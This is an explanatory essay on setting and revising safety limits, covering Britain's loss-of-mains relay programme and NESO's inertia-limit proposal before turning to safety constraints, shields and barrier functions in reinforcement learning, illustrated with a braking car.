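In 2013 the old settings were still cheap to keep. National Grid expected them to cost £9.5 million that year, and changing every relay could have cost four times as much. The change was predicted to pay for itself within a year, but that year started from 2017, when National Grid expected the old settings to cost £187 million annually. Anyone who doubted the forecast could reasonably have preferred to wait.

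Under the original plan, the owners who paid to alter their relays would also have gained little from the change. National Grid put the cost at £135,000 for the owner of a synchronous generator that needed new settings, a risk assessment and further work. Relaxing the relay could also expose the machine to damage costing about £100,000 per incident, though the risk assessment was meant to make this unlikely. The savings went to everyone who paid the operator's balancing charge, which was then split equally between generators and consumers. An owner who refused to change a relay would get almost the same benefit from everyone else's changes.

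When the industry consulted on the new settings in 2013, about as many responses challenged the need for change as supported it, and several asked for a way to recover the cost. The Joint GCRP/DCRP Workgroup's *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances* (2013) records that the group discussed the request but decided it was outside its terms of reference. A national program eventually paid owners with money from the balancing charge, but it did not open for applications until October 2019. It then received 2,031 applications in six weeks. The payments probably helped, although owners also knew the change would soon be compulsory.

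Starting with the larger sites delayed most of the benefit. In its 2013 assessment, National Grid predicted that changing only sites of 5 MW or more would reduce the cost of the old settings in 2018–19 from £253 million to £248 million, a saving of 2%. The operator had to hold the whole grid to 0.125 Hz per second as long as enough small generators could still trip at that rate. The national program's first round had the same problem. The approved changes covered about 17% of the capacity that needed work. The operator expected them to save up to £10 million a year by reducing the vector-shift risk, but expected no saving yet from the RoCoF changes because too many sensitive relays remained.

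Most of the savings depended on existing small sites, and Ofgem (2019) did not approve the change for them until August 2019, five years after its decision on larger sites.

By then nobody had a complete list of the relays. The program initially estimated that 2 to 10 GW of generation had sensitive RoCoF protection. After more than a year of applications, the range was still 3.5 to 7.9 GW. Only about 5% of applicants had RoCoF relays, half the share the operator had expected. Stein told Utility Week that the message might not have reached the relays' owners, or that there might be fewer of these relays than the operator thought. The network companies wrote to more than 11,000 sites and had heard back from 7% by early 2021. They also advertised in a magazine for farmers and landowners, some of whom had generators on their land but no technical staff.

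The smallest sites were the hardest to justify changing. Those running the program believed that more than 40,000 sites below 250 kW had not applied, with a combined capacity of less than 1 GW. Even at the minimum payment of £500 per site, changing them all would cost £20 million, or at least £20,000 per megawatt. That is more than fourteen times the cost per megawatt in the first round, and it excludes the work of finding the owners.

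Some relays could not be given the new setting. In the first round, more owners than expected applied to replace their relays, which cost several times as much as resetting or disabling them. The operator then restricted replacements to synchronous generators and to a type of wind turbine whose generator is partly connected directly to the grid. Other owners had to reset or disable theirs. Many inverters had the protection built into their software, so the program also required asking manufacturers whether an inverter had it and how to change it.

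Even after the deadline, the operator didn't know the status of the last 6% of capacity, about 1.5 GW. The program has closed to applications, but SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* says owners must still declare whether they comply. Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* warns that the company could ultimately disconnect sites that do not. Disconnection is a severe penalty for a small site, but the threat gives owners a reason to reply, which a £500 payment may not.

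### Equipment left under old rules

Regulators can avoid most of these difficulties by applying a new limit only to new equipment. National Grid's 2013 assessment found no additional cost for generators not yet built, because their owners could choose the right setting from the start. But existing equipment then keeps its old behavior until it is retired, which can take decades.

Britain's 2014 decision covered only larger sites, so owners could connect new small generators with sensitive relays for almost four more years. The national program accepted any eligible site connected before February 2018, so it paid to change some relays that were only a few years old. A 2014 rule for new small sites would have cost little and left fewer relays to find later.

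Texas requires new batteries to actively support the grid when its voltage or frequency is disturbed, but exempts older ones. How much this helps depends on how fast the fleet grows. If a grid has 10 GW of exempt batteries and adds 5 GW of new ones each year, half the fleet provides the support after two years and three-quarters after six. If the grid stops adding batteries after the first year, two-thirds of the fleet remains exempt until the older units retire. An exemption therefore works best when new equipment soon outnumbers the old. With Britain's relays, that did not happen in time to prevent the costs.

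The United States as a whole took longer to make ride-through compulsory for large solar and wind farms. The Blue Cut fire revealed the problem in 2016, but for the next seven years NERC relied mainly on alerts, guidelines and an existing standard that did not prevent the losses near Odessa. In October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order No. 901, which directed NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based generation. NERC had to submit them in stages between November 2024 and November 2026, and all must be in force by the start of 2030, more than thirteen years after the fire.

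Three of the new standards deal with failures that investigators found in California and Texas. PRC-028 requires plants to have equipment that records disturbances, so engineers can work out why an inverter disconnected. PRC-029 requires plants to ride through specified voltage and frequency disturbances, whereas the earlier standard covered only their protection settings. PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected drops in output and correct the cause. FERC approved PRC-028 and PRC-030 in February 2025 and PRC-029 in July.

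PRC-029 also exempts some existing plants, but on narrower grounds than age. The owner must show that the plant's hardware prevents it from meeting the requirement, and the exemption ends when the owner replaces that hardware. If changing the software or settings would make the plant compliant, the owner must make the change. Britain treated its relays similarly, normally having them reset rather than replaced.

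Exempt plants still affect the rest of the grid. If a fault could disturb 1,000 MW of solar power and 300 MW of it is exempt, the operator has to assume it may lose those 300 MW and hold reserves to replace them. The owners avoid buying new hardware, while everyone who pays for the reserves bears the cost of the exemption for as long as the old equipment runs.

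## How is a new limit shown to be safe?

An operator that keeps to a limit gains no experience of running beyond it. When NESO proposed lowering Britain's minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA.s in March 2025, it had no record of how the grid behaves between those levels.

The event that the limit guards against is also too rare to count. If load shedding happens at random, then

chance of no event in T years = e^(−T / average interval)

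If load shedding happens once every 30 years on average, the chance of ten years without it is 72%. If it happens once every 15 years, the chance is still 51%, so ten years without an event hardly distinguishes the two rates. To be 95% confident that load shedding happens no more than once every 30 years on average, the operator would need about 90 years without an event, and the grid would have changed by then. According to NESO, low frequency has triggered load shedding in Britain twice since privatization in 1990, in May 2008 and August 2019. Both events came before the grid had its present relays and fast reserves.

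NESO therefore has to estimate the risk with a model, and test the model on smaller disturbances that happen often.

### From a policy to a number of years

After the 2019 power cut, the operator began an annual review of how much it should spend on protection against frequency disturbances. The 2025 review recommended the lower inertia limit and an extra 200 MW of Dynamic Containment, the fast reserve that batteries provide. NESO already held 100 MW of that extra reserve.

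Engineers usually define the risk from a disturbance as its probability multiplied by its impact, then add up the risks from all possible disturbances. NESO measures impact by how far the frequency falls. Its thresholds are 49.5 Hz, the usual legal limit; 49.2 Hz, the lowest it will accept after losing a single source of power; and 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts.

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) explains the calculation. For each half-hour of the year, the model calculates the largest loss of power that the planned inertia and reserves could absorb without the frequency crossing each threshold. It compares this with the losses that might occur, including the output of any small generators whose relays would trip as a result. It then adds up the probabilities of the losses that are too large.

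The simplest event is the failure of one source of power, such as a power station. NESO estimates its probability from three years of outages, averaged over plants of the same type. A network fault can also disconnect a power station and trip nearby vector-shift relays, and NESO uses records of past faults to estimate how likely this is. The hardest events to estimate are simultaneous ones, in which several large units fail at nearly the same time. These are too rare and varied for NESO to model their causes, so it estimates their frequency from past cases.

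NESO holds enough inertia and reserve to cover every single failure, so simultaneous events are the main source of risk. It models a large simultaneous event (the "upper quantile") and an extreme one (the "peak"). The extreme event often exceeds 2 GW. Six years of data suggest that such an event happens about once in 272 years, but NESO assumes once in 30 years to be cautious.

A simplified version of the calculation comes close to NESO's results:

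falls below 49.2 Hz per year ≈ 1/30 + r × s

The first term is the yearly rate of the extreme event. In the second, r is the number of large simultaneous events per year and s is the share of time when the reserves could not cover one. NESO puts r at 0.73. With the extra 200 MW, the reserves would cover such an event 98.8% of the time, so s is 1.2%. The total is about 0.042 a year, or once in 24 years. NESO's own estimate is once in 23 years.

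NESO estimates that load shedding would happen once in 30 years. That estimate mostly reflects how often NESO assumes the extreme event happens, because it expects the event to push grid frequency below 48.8 Hz even with the extra reserve. The figure is a model result based on a cautious assumption, not a measurement.

### Why one estimate got worse

In its 2024 review, NESO estimated that the frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 27 years if NESO held no extra reserve. A year later, the estimate for the same inertia limit was once in 7.3 years. The estimate changed because NESO had reexamined the failures of 2019 to 2024 and found that large simultaneous events were much more common than it had assumed, not because the grid had become weaker. It raised the estimated rate of these events from one in 20 years to about one every 16 months (0.73 a year).

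The simplified formula reproduces most of this change. An estimate of once in 7.3 years implies that, without extra reserve, a large simultaneous event would exceed the reserves about 14% of the time. With the old rate of 0.05 such events a year, the formula gives 1/30 + 0.05 × 0.14, which is about 0.04 a year, or once in 25 years.

| Change in NESO's model | Average time between falls below 49.2 Hz |
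|---|---|
| Minimum inertia reduced from 140 to 102 GVA.s | From 7.40 to 7.24 years |
| Simultaneous events given their new rate | From 27 to 7.3 years |
| 200 MW of extra reserve added at 102 GVA.s | From 7 to 23 years |

Inertia has by far the smallest effect of the three, because NESO buys slightly more fast reserve when inertia is lower and the model assumes that the reserve works. The case for 102 GVA.s therefore depends less on inertia than on how often large failures happen and how reliably batteries respond to them.

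On 14 March 2025, after the period NESO had reviewed, three generating units failed almost together, with a loss of about 1.8 GW. The chance of at least one such event in a given year is about 5% at the old rate and about 52% at the new rate. The event fits the new rate much better, although one event cannot establish the rate.

The combined proposal would reduce the risk from about once in 13 years to once in 23, based on NESO's table and the 100 MW of extra reserve it was already holding. The larger improvement, from once in 7.3 years to once in 23, leaves that reserve out of the starting point. The regulator, Ofgem, has also given inconsistent figures for the risk under the existing 120 GVA.s limit, with once in 23 years in December 2025 and once in 7.3 years in May 2026.

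### The regulator's refusal

NESO consulted the industry from 3 March to 7 April 2025 and received seven responses. On 6 May, the panel that oversees Britain's grid security standard voted on whether to send the proposal to the regulator, Ofgem. Four members supported it and three abstained. Ofgem considered the response too limited for such a significant change, so it held its own consultation in August and September. About a third of the 15 respondents supported the proposal. Many of the others objected to its pace, since NESO planned to wait as little as five weeks between lowering the limit to 110 GVA.s and lowering it to 102.

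On 12 December 2025, Ofgem refused to approve the change, saying it had "not been able to form an opinion", mainly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions. Ofgem did not conclude that 102 GVA.s was dangerous, and it told NESO to resubmit by 31 March 2026.

Ofgem had also commissioned an independent review from Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde. In *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions* (2026), Bell supported NESO's general approach and did not conclude that the lower limit would be too risky. But he found it "impossible" to judge the once-in-23-years estimate from what NESO had published.

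One of his objections was that NESO had published little evidence that its simulations match reality. It had compared them with three real disturbances, which happened when inertia was 276, 210 and 172 GVA.s. Even the lowest figure is 69% above the proposed limit, so the simulations had not been tested close to the conditions in which NESO wanted to rely on them. In the simulation of the 2019 power cut, frequency fell faster and much lower than it had in reality. NESO had simulated the event with its current reserves instead of those it held in 2019, which may explain some of the difference.

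The consulting firm Accenture had already reviewed the work, but it checked only that NESO had followed its own process, and it used tests that NESO supplied. The review did not cover the model's code, and Bell thought the review added little.

Bell also pointed out that the model treats Britain as a single point with one frequency, so it cannot show regional differences in frequency like those during the 2012 cable failure. He accepted such a model as a first approximation, provided NESO made cautious allowances for what the model leaves out, but he could not tell from the published documents whether NESO had done so.

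Some of those allowances concern relays on small generators. NESO did not know exactly how much small generation each part of the network had, or how its protection was set. Bell was also concerned that load shedding might fail to stop a collapse, because it disconnects small generators along with customers. The last full review of the load-shedding scheme was in 2001, and NESO planned to start another in 2026.

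The probabilities also depend directly on how NESO counts repeated failures. If a power station fails several times within 24 hours, NESO counts one failure, reasoning that the station is probably struggling to restart. Bell objected that each failure disturbs the grid again, so each should count.

Bell's most basic objection is that NESO's method gives no way to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and better data would not resolve this. The method can show that 200 MW of extra reserve reduces risk cheaply and that the next 100 MW achieves less for the same money, but not whether once in 23 years is good enough. Bell recommended that the industry discuss acceptable risk openly.

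### What NESO added

When NESO resubmitted the proposal on 31 March 2026, it kept the same inertia limit and extra reserve but changed the supporting evidence and the plan for introducing the limit.

As validation, NESO cited the close match between its simulation and the March 2025 event, and said its control room uses the same model. Another consultancy, ISC, had rebuilt the simulation in different software and got the same results. That is good evidence that NESO's code solves its equations correctly, but both versions would share any error in the equations.

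NESO also listed assumptions that probably make its estimates too pessimistic:

- The frequency is already 0.15 Hz away from 50 Hz when the failure happens.
- Every reserve responds as slowly as its contract allows.
- Units that fail within seconds or minutes of each other all fail at the same instant.
- Customers' equipment and small generators provide very little inertia, at a level that past disturbances exceeded about 95% of the time.
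- Batteries and power stations give no help below 49.5 Hz beyond what NESO has paid for, although newer ones must respond if they have power to spare.

The evidence on fast reserves was mostly reassuring. A Dynamic Containment provider must start responding within 0.55 seconds of measuring a change in frequency and reach full output within one second. NESO showed a unit that responded much faster than required in June 2025 and reported that others generally do too. In September 2025, it raised its requirement from an average of about 1,200 MW to more than 1,600 MW for parts of two days and bought the full amount.

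All the providers are batteries, however, and their contracts do not specify how they must measure frequency, though NESO is working on a standard. The false readings during the Blue Cut fire show why the method matters. Bell had warned that many sites may run similar software and so share the same error, a weakness that spinning machines do not have.

NESO also published figures for the relays left after the national replacement program. It allowed for up to 383 MW of generation that could trip at 0.5 Hz per second or less, including 126 MW at the old threshold of 0.125 Hz per second. More than half of the 383 MW was either a margin for uncertainty or capacity whose owners had not formally reported a change. Up to 1,717 MW still had vector-shift protection, but a fault affects only the relays in its own region. The largest loss in a region is typically about 131 MW.

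Most relays are now set to disconnect small generators when the frequency changes at 1 Hz per second. NESO expects that at this rate most small generators would start to disconnect and cause a nationwide power cut. With 102 GVA.s of inertia, it would take a sudden loss of about 3.3 GW to make the frequency change that fast, and the new limit was designed for a loss of 1.8 GW.

The reply was weaker on local effects. NESO defended its single-point model as standard practice and gave regional figures for vector shift, but it did not simulate how frequency would vary between regions. It also continued to count repeated failures within 24 hours as one. The industry panel raised no objections on 29 April, and Ofgem approved the proposal on 28 May 2026, finding that NESO had now explained its assumptions well enough.

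### A trial that can be reversed

NESO's revised plan lowers the limit to 110 GVA.s for at least ten weeks and then to 102 GVA.s for at least another ten. Ten weeks gives each control-room team two separate weeks of experience. Before moving on, NESO will check several criteria:

| Criterion | What NESO will look for |
|---|---|
| Everyday frequency | Time spent 0.15 and 0.20 Hz away from normal stays in line with the season |
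| A real disturbance | At least one that changes the frequency by 0.125 Hz per second or more at low inertia, with results compared with the model |
| Time at low inertia | At least 20 half-hours between the old minimum and the new one |
| Unexpected behavior | Nothing new that NESO can attribute to lower inertia |
| Fast reserves | Enough available, and performing as required |

If the grid does not meet the criteria, NESO will extend the stage, normally by five weeks. If NESO finds a significant risk, it will return to the previous limit.

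The trial is too short to measure the risk of a major power cut. Even if the frequency falls below 49.2 Hz once in 23 years, the chance of seeing this during 20 weeks is only about 2%. But the trial can test the model in conditions that the grid has not recently experienced. At 110 GVA.s, a loss of only about 550 MW causes a disturbance of 0.125 Hz per second, and losses of that size are much more common than losses of 1,800 MW. If the frequency then behaves as the model predicted, NESO has better grounds for trusting the model about larger losses, although the batteries will have responded to a loss less than a third the size of the 1,800 MW loss that matters most.

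Some of the criteria are undemanding. Twenty half-hours is ten hours, or about 0.6% of a ten-week stage. NESO has not said how large a departure from seasonal norms would count as a failure, and it will judge the results itself. Setting the criteria in advance still makes a bad result harder to explain away.

Being able to reverse a change also limits the harm from a mistake. NESO can restore the old minimum by paying for more synchronous machines to run, as long as enough of them remain available. Changing the relays back would mean revisiting thousands of sites.

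Ireland's grid operators have used trials to loosen a limit several times. They cap the share of power that comes from sources without synchronous generators, which they calculate as

share = (wind + solar + imports by cable) / (demand + exports by cable)

The cap was 50% until 2015. The operators ran trials at 55% in 2015, 60% in 2016, 65% in 2017, and both 70% and 75% in 2021. They adopted 75% permanently in 2022, and that was still the cap in the 2025 review of system strength described earlier. With 5,000 MW of demand and no exports, each step allowed another 250 MW of wind or solar power. Small steps keep each trial close to conditions the operators already understand, so any surprise is less likely to be large.

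Britain's trial was slow to start. At NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) on 22 July, eight weeks after the approval, NESO answered a question from someone who assumed the reduction had not yet happened, but gave no date for it. If the first stage had not begun by then, the second could not finish before 9 December 2026.

The questioner also asked NESO to confirm that the grid's inertia had always stayed above the existing minimum. Published data showed inertia as low as 43 GVA.s on 1 June, but those figures leave out machines that NESO pays specifically to stabilize the grid. NESO acknowledged that the data were incomplete and said it had paused updates while it decided what to publish. It did not answer the question about the minimum. Without complete figures, outsiders cannot check whether NESO is meeting the existing minimum or follow the trial of the next one.

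The annual review has fallen behind as well. In March 2026, while the 2025 proposal was still awaiting approval, Ofgem agreed to NESO's request to skip the 2026 review so that NESO could rework the scope and methods for 2027. The main risk estimates behind the new limit are for 2025–26, which had ended before Ofgem approved the limit. NESO's preliminary estimate for 2026–27 was slightly better, at once in 27 years with the extra reserve, but NESO had planned to reassess it in the review it skipped.

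## How are constraints built into learning agents, and what can be guaranteed when conditions change?

A grid operator's limits are written in documents that people interpret. AI agents that learn by reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions bring reward, need limits that a computer can apply. Engineers commonly use a budget for expected harm, a filter on actions, or a condition on how a physical system may move. Each contains an assumption about the world, but in a different place.

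A braking car illustrates all three. If a car travels at speed v and its brakes slow it at rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, ignoring reaction time. It must keep at least that gap in case the vehicle ahead stops instantly. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road, with braking of 8 m/s², the gap is 400/16 = 25 m. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s², it is 50 m. Suppose engineers tested the car on dry roads, added a margin of 5 m, and set the minimum gap at 30 m.

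### A budget for expected harm

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action u and receives a reward r. It then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and u. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for harm and a budget d. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

maximize E[Σ r(s, u)] subject to E[Σ c(s, u)] ≤ d

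Here Σ adds up the steps of one episode, such as a car trip, and E is the average over many episodes.

The cost function and the budget contain the assumption about the world. Suppose the cost is 1 for each second with a gap under 30 m, and the budget is 5 per trip. On a wet road, a car that stays 35 m behind the vehicle ahead incurs no cost, although it could not stop in time. The engineers could instead set a cost of 1 for each collision and a budget of one collision per 1,000 trips. That cost stays correct in any weather because it measures the harm itself. But the agent's estimate of how often its actions lead to collisions comes from dry roads, and without other evidence it can correct that estimate only by crashing.

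A budget of this kind also limits only the average. A car that drives recklessly on one trip in 100 and crashes on a tenth of those trips still averages one collision per 1,000 trips. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) lists stricter alternatives. A hard constraint applies at every step, a chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, and risk-sensitive criteria limit the severity of the worst outcomes.

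### A filter on actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield, which checks each action against a safety specification. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Either way, the protection does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so it covers an untrained agent too.

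Engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model permits, and find the set W of states from which the system can always avoid an unsafe state. The shield allows action u in state s only if every next state the model permits is in W. For example, the shield has to slow a car heading for a cliff long before the edge, because W excludes every state from which the car can no longer stop in time.

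The assumption is in the model, which assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s². At that rate, the car stops from 20 m/s in 25 m, and the engineers' margin raises this to 30 m. The shield allows any action while the gap is at least 30 m and only full braking below that. On a wet road, the car follows a truck at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 m. The agent keeps proposing to hold its speed, and the shield allows it each time. When the truck hits an obstacle and stops dead, the agent proposes full braking, which the shield also allows.

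| Distance since braking began | Speed on a dry road | Speed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 10 m | 15.5 m/s | 17.9 m/s |
| 20 m | 8.9 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 25 m | Stopped | 14.1 m/s |
| 35 m | | 11.0 m/s, collision |

The car hits the truck at about 40 km/h, even though the shield has approved every action. A more flexible rule might not help. Tomashevskiy defines the safe gap in driving experiments as d₀ + hv, which grows with speed v, but d₀ and h still have to come from an assumption about how well cars brake.

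### A condition on motion

Control engineers often describe a physical system by an equation, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, u is the control input, f describes how the system moves by itself, and g describes how strongly the control affects it. They also choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. It is a control barrier function if some available control always satisfies

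∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may therefore shrink while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if a sufficiently smooth controller always satisfies the condition. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), older conditions were stricter than necessary because they kept the margin from shrinking at all, even when it was large.

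For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is h = gap − v²/(2a). If u is the braking in m/s², h changes at a rate of −v + vu/a. With a = 8, v = 20 and α(h) = h, the condition becomes

−20 + 2.5u + (gap − 25) ≥ 0

| Gap at 20 m/s | Braking required by the condition | Can the car still stop on a dry road? | On a wet road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | None | Yes | Just |
| 45 m | None | Yes | No |
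| 35 m | At least 4 m/s² | Yes | No |
| 25 m | 8 m/s² | Just | No |

On the wet road, the condition first requires braking when it is already too late to stop. The assumption is in the dynamics, f and g, and in this example also in h, which contains the braking figure. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) makes control barrier functions more robust to errors in the measured state, but that would not help here because the car measures its gap and speed correctly.

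### Guarantees for a changing environment

Some researchers study what they can guarantee about an agent that keeps learning while its environment changes. They usually measure regret and violation over K episodes. Regret is the total reward the agent lost compared with a benchmark policy that meets the constraint. Violation is the total amount by which the agent missed the constraint. If either total grows more slowly than K, its average per episode shrinks toward zero.

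These guarantees need some limit on change. *Bandits in Flux* (2026), which studies simpler problems with no changing state, notes that without further assumptions nobody can bound the worst-case regret against a benchmark that changes over time. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, therefore assume a variation budget, a cap on the total change over all episodes. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, use a similar budget. For the cost function it is

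B = Σ max |cₖ₊₁(s, u) − cₖ(s, u)|

where the maximum is over all states and actions, and the sum covers every step of every pair of consecutive episodes. They add similar sums for rewards and for the probabilities of moving between states. A road that changes from dry to wet once uses the same budget over 1,000 trips as over a million. If it changes on every trip, the budget has to grow in proportion to the number of trips.

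For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Ding and Lavaei prove that regret and violation over K episodes each grow at most like K^(2/3) × B^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. Their B also counts changes in the best policy. With B = 1 and a million episodes, the bound is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. If B grows in proportion to K, so does the bound, and it no longer guarantees anything useful.

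To get this result, the agent must know B, or an upper limit on it, and a margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint in every episode. If it does not know a margin, it needs a forecast of how much the constraint and the dynamics will change in each stretch of episodes. The bounds then weaken to either K^(2/3) for regret and K^(5/6) for violation, or K^(3/4) for both.

Wei and colleagues reduce the guaranteed violation to zero, but their agent has more regret. The agent aims for a slightly stricter constraint than the real one, and the difference offsets its learning errors. It also restarts every K^0.6 / B^(2/3) episodes so that it doesn't rely on outdated data. When K is 100,000 episodes, it restarts every 1,000 episodes if B is 1 and every 250 if B is 8. If B is unknown, the agent can try different guesses, but its regret then grows like K^(8/9) instead of K^(4/5).

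"Zero violation" here is an expected net total, so the agent can fall short in some episodes and make up for it in others. The guarantee holds only when K is large enough. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, object that avoiding one collision does not "repair" an earlier crash. They count only the episodes that exceed the limit, and prove that regret and violation grow at most like √K + C, where C is the sum over all episodes of how far each episode's average rewards and costs are from a fixed set of values.

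B and C can differ greatly for the same change. Suppose the cost of an action is 0 for the first half of a million trips and 1 for the second half. The cost changes once, so B is 1. But no fixed value is close to both 0 and 1, so C is 500,000 and a bound based on C guarantees almost nothing. Specification drift often involves a lasting change like this one, such as the growth of solar power in Germany, so a bound based on B is more useful in those cases.

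| Result | What may change | Regret | Violation | Can good episodes offset bad ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known margin | Rewards, costs and dynamics | K^(2/3) × B^(1/3) | K^(2/3) × B^(1/3) | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, B known | Rewards, costs and dynamics | K^(4/5) × B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, B unknown | Rewards, costs and dynamics | K^(8/9) × B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | Yes |
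| Stradi and colleagues (2024) | Rewards and costs | √K + C | √K + C | No |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | Rewards and costs | √K | √K | No |

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) gives the strongest and newest bound in the table. The bound holds even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. It grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, while the bound for the best earlier method for the same class of problems grows as K^(3/4). Over a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(3/4) is about 32,000.

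This result is compatible with a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation low when constraints change arbitrarily, because the two use different benchmarks. Mannor and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy that meets the constraint on average, while Yu and colleagues compare it with the best fixed policy that meets the constraint in every episode. If the car cannot observe the weather, that fixed policy keeps a 50 m gap on every trip, so low regret means only that the agent does about as well as a very cautious driver. The guarantee also requires the dynamics to stay fixed, so it does not cover a road that changes how the car brakes.

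*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees that depend on how much the constraints change, again for problems with no changing state. If the agent learns every action's cost after each round, the bounds on regret and violation are both √K + C, where C now counts changes in the constraints alone. Changes in the rewards, however large, don't weaken these bounds. If the agent sees only the cost of the action it took, the bound on violation stays the same but regret can rise to √K + C√K.

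All these methods need accurate feedback about harm. The agent must observe either the cost of what it did or the whole cost function after each episode. If the car's cost function still counts only gaps under 30 m, the car can crash repeatedly on wet roads while its recorded violation stays at zero. The theorems limit how far the agent exceeds the cost limit it was given, but they don't guarantee that the cost still measures harm.

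### Staying safe at every step

A total that grows slowly can still include serious accidents. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, guarantee no violations at all, if the constraint changes by at most δ between rounds and the agent starts from an action it knows to be safe. Suppose an action x is safe when g(x) ≤ 0. The agent sees the constraint function gₜ₋₁ after the previous round and now chooses an action with gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0. Since the new constraint differs by at most δ,

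gₜ(x) ≤ gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0

and the action is still safe. If rain raises the required gap by at most 1 m per round, a car that always keeps 1 m more than the last required gap stays safe as the requirement rises from 25 to 50 m. If the road can become fully wet within one round, δ is 25 m, and the car must keep 50 m even when the road is dry.

Their proof covers only separate decisions in each round, where actions don't affect later states. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies agents whose actions do affect later states, under constraints that must hold in every episode. It starts from a policy known to satisfy those constraints by a margin, and draws the costs from a distribution that does not change.

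### Two worlds that look the same

Hamoud and colleagues assume gradual change because a sudden change could make safety impossible to guarantee. This problem affects any rule based on observation, however the agent learns.

Imagine two worlds. The road is dry in one and wet in the other, but the car's sensors cannot detect the difference. The car is traveling at 20 m/s, 50 m behind a truck, and has made exactly the same observations in both worlds. The agent now proposes closing the gap to 30 m. This is safe on the dry road, but on the wet road the car could no longer stop in time. A safety rule R takes the observations so far, o₁ to oₜ, and the proposed action u, and returns a decision:

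R(o₁, …, oₜ, u) = allow or forbid

The rule R receives the same inputs on the wet road and the dry road, so it must return the same decision on both. Allowing the step permits a dangerous action on the wet road, while forbidding it blocks a safe action on the dry road. A better learning algorithm can produce a different R, but any R has this limitation when the inputs are identical.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the rule allows the step with probability p, it allows a dangerous step in the wet world with probability p and blocks a safe one in the dry world with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

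Imperfect information reduces the total of the two error rates. Suppose an action is dangerous only on wet roads, and the rule forbids it whenever a rain sensor reports "wet". If the sensor reports "wet" on 90% of wet roads and 5% of dry ones, the rule permits the action on 10% of wet roads and blocks it on 5% of dry ones. These error rates add up to 15%, and no rule that uses only this sensor can make the total smaller. Engineers can still reduce one error rate by accepting an increase in the other.

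Engineers made this choice with Britain's loss-of-mains relays, whose less sensitive setting reduced false alarms but made missed separations slightly more likely.

The argument applies only if the two worlds look identical until the harmful step, so it doesn't apply if a safe test can tell them apart beforehand. Braking at 3 m/s² wouldn't do this, because both roads allow it, but trying to brake at 6 m/s² would, because the car can manage only 4 on the wet road. The test must be safe on both roads, so the car has to do it while the gap is still at least 50 m.

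Outside information, such as a warning from another car, can also help. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent can explore without ever entering an undesirable state only if it has external knowledge. This knowledge may be probabilistic. If undetectable wet roads occur on only one trip in 10,000, engineers may accept the risk. They are then using a chance constraint, which can also go out of date if the car moves to a rainier region.

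The learning results are consistent with this argument. The methods that use variation budgets allow some violations while the agent learns about a change. Hamoud and colleagues allow none, but they assume that the environment cannot change suddenly.

### Designing for the worst case

If engineers cannot distinguish the two worlds and will not accept the risk, they have to forbid every action that is unsafe in either. This is called a robust constraint. They choose a set of environments that the agent might face and require the limit to hold in all of them:

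E[Σ c(s, u)] ≤ d for every environment in the set

If a car's braking could be anywhere from 4 to 8 m/s², the weakest braking determines the safe gap, which is 50 m at 20 m/s. A shield can use the same approach. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield's model to be conservative, meaning that it covers everything the real environment might do. If the model includes both dry and wet roads, the shield keeps the car at least 50 m back. Britain's grid operator similarly assumed that every reserve would respond as slowly as its contract allowed.

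But the rule also forbids safe actions. If 10% of trips are on wet roads, the 50 m gap is longer than necessary on the other 90%. The table shows how this drawback grows as the engineers prepare for worse roads, assuming each car is 5 m long.

| Weakest braking assumed | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Highest speed with a 25 m gap | Cars per lane per hour at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 20 m/s | 2,400 |
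| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 14.1 m/s | 1,310 |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 10 m/s | 690 |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 7.1 m/s | 350 |

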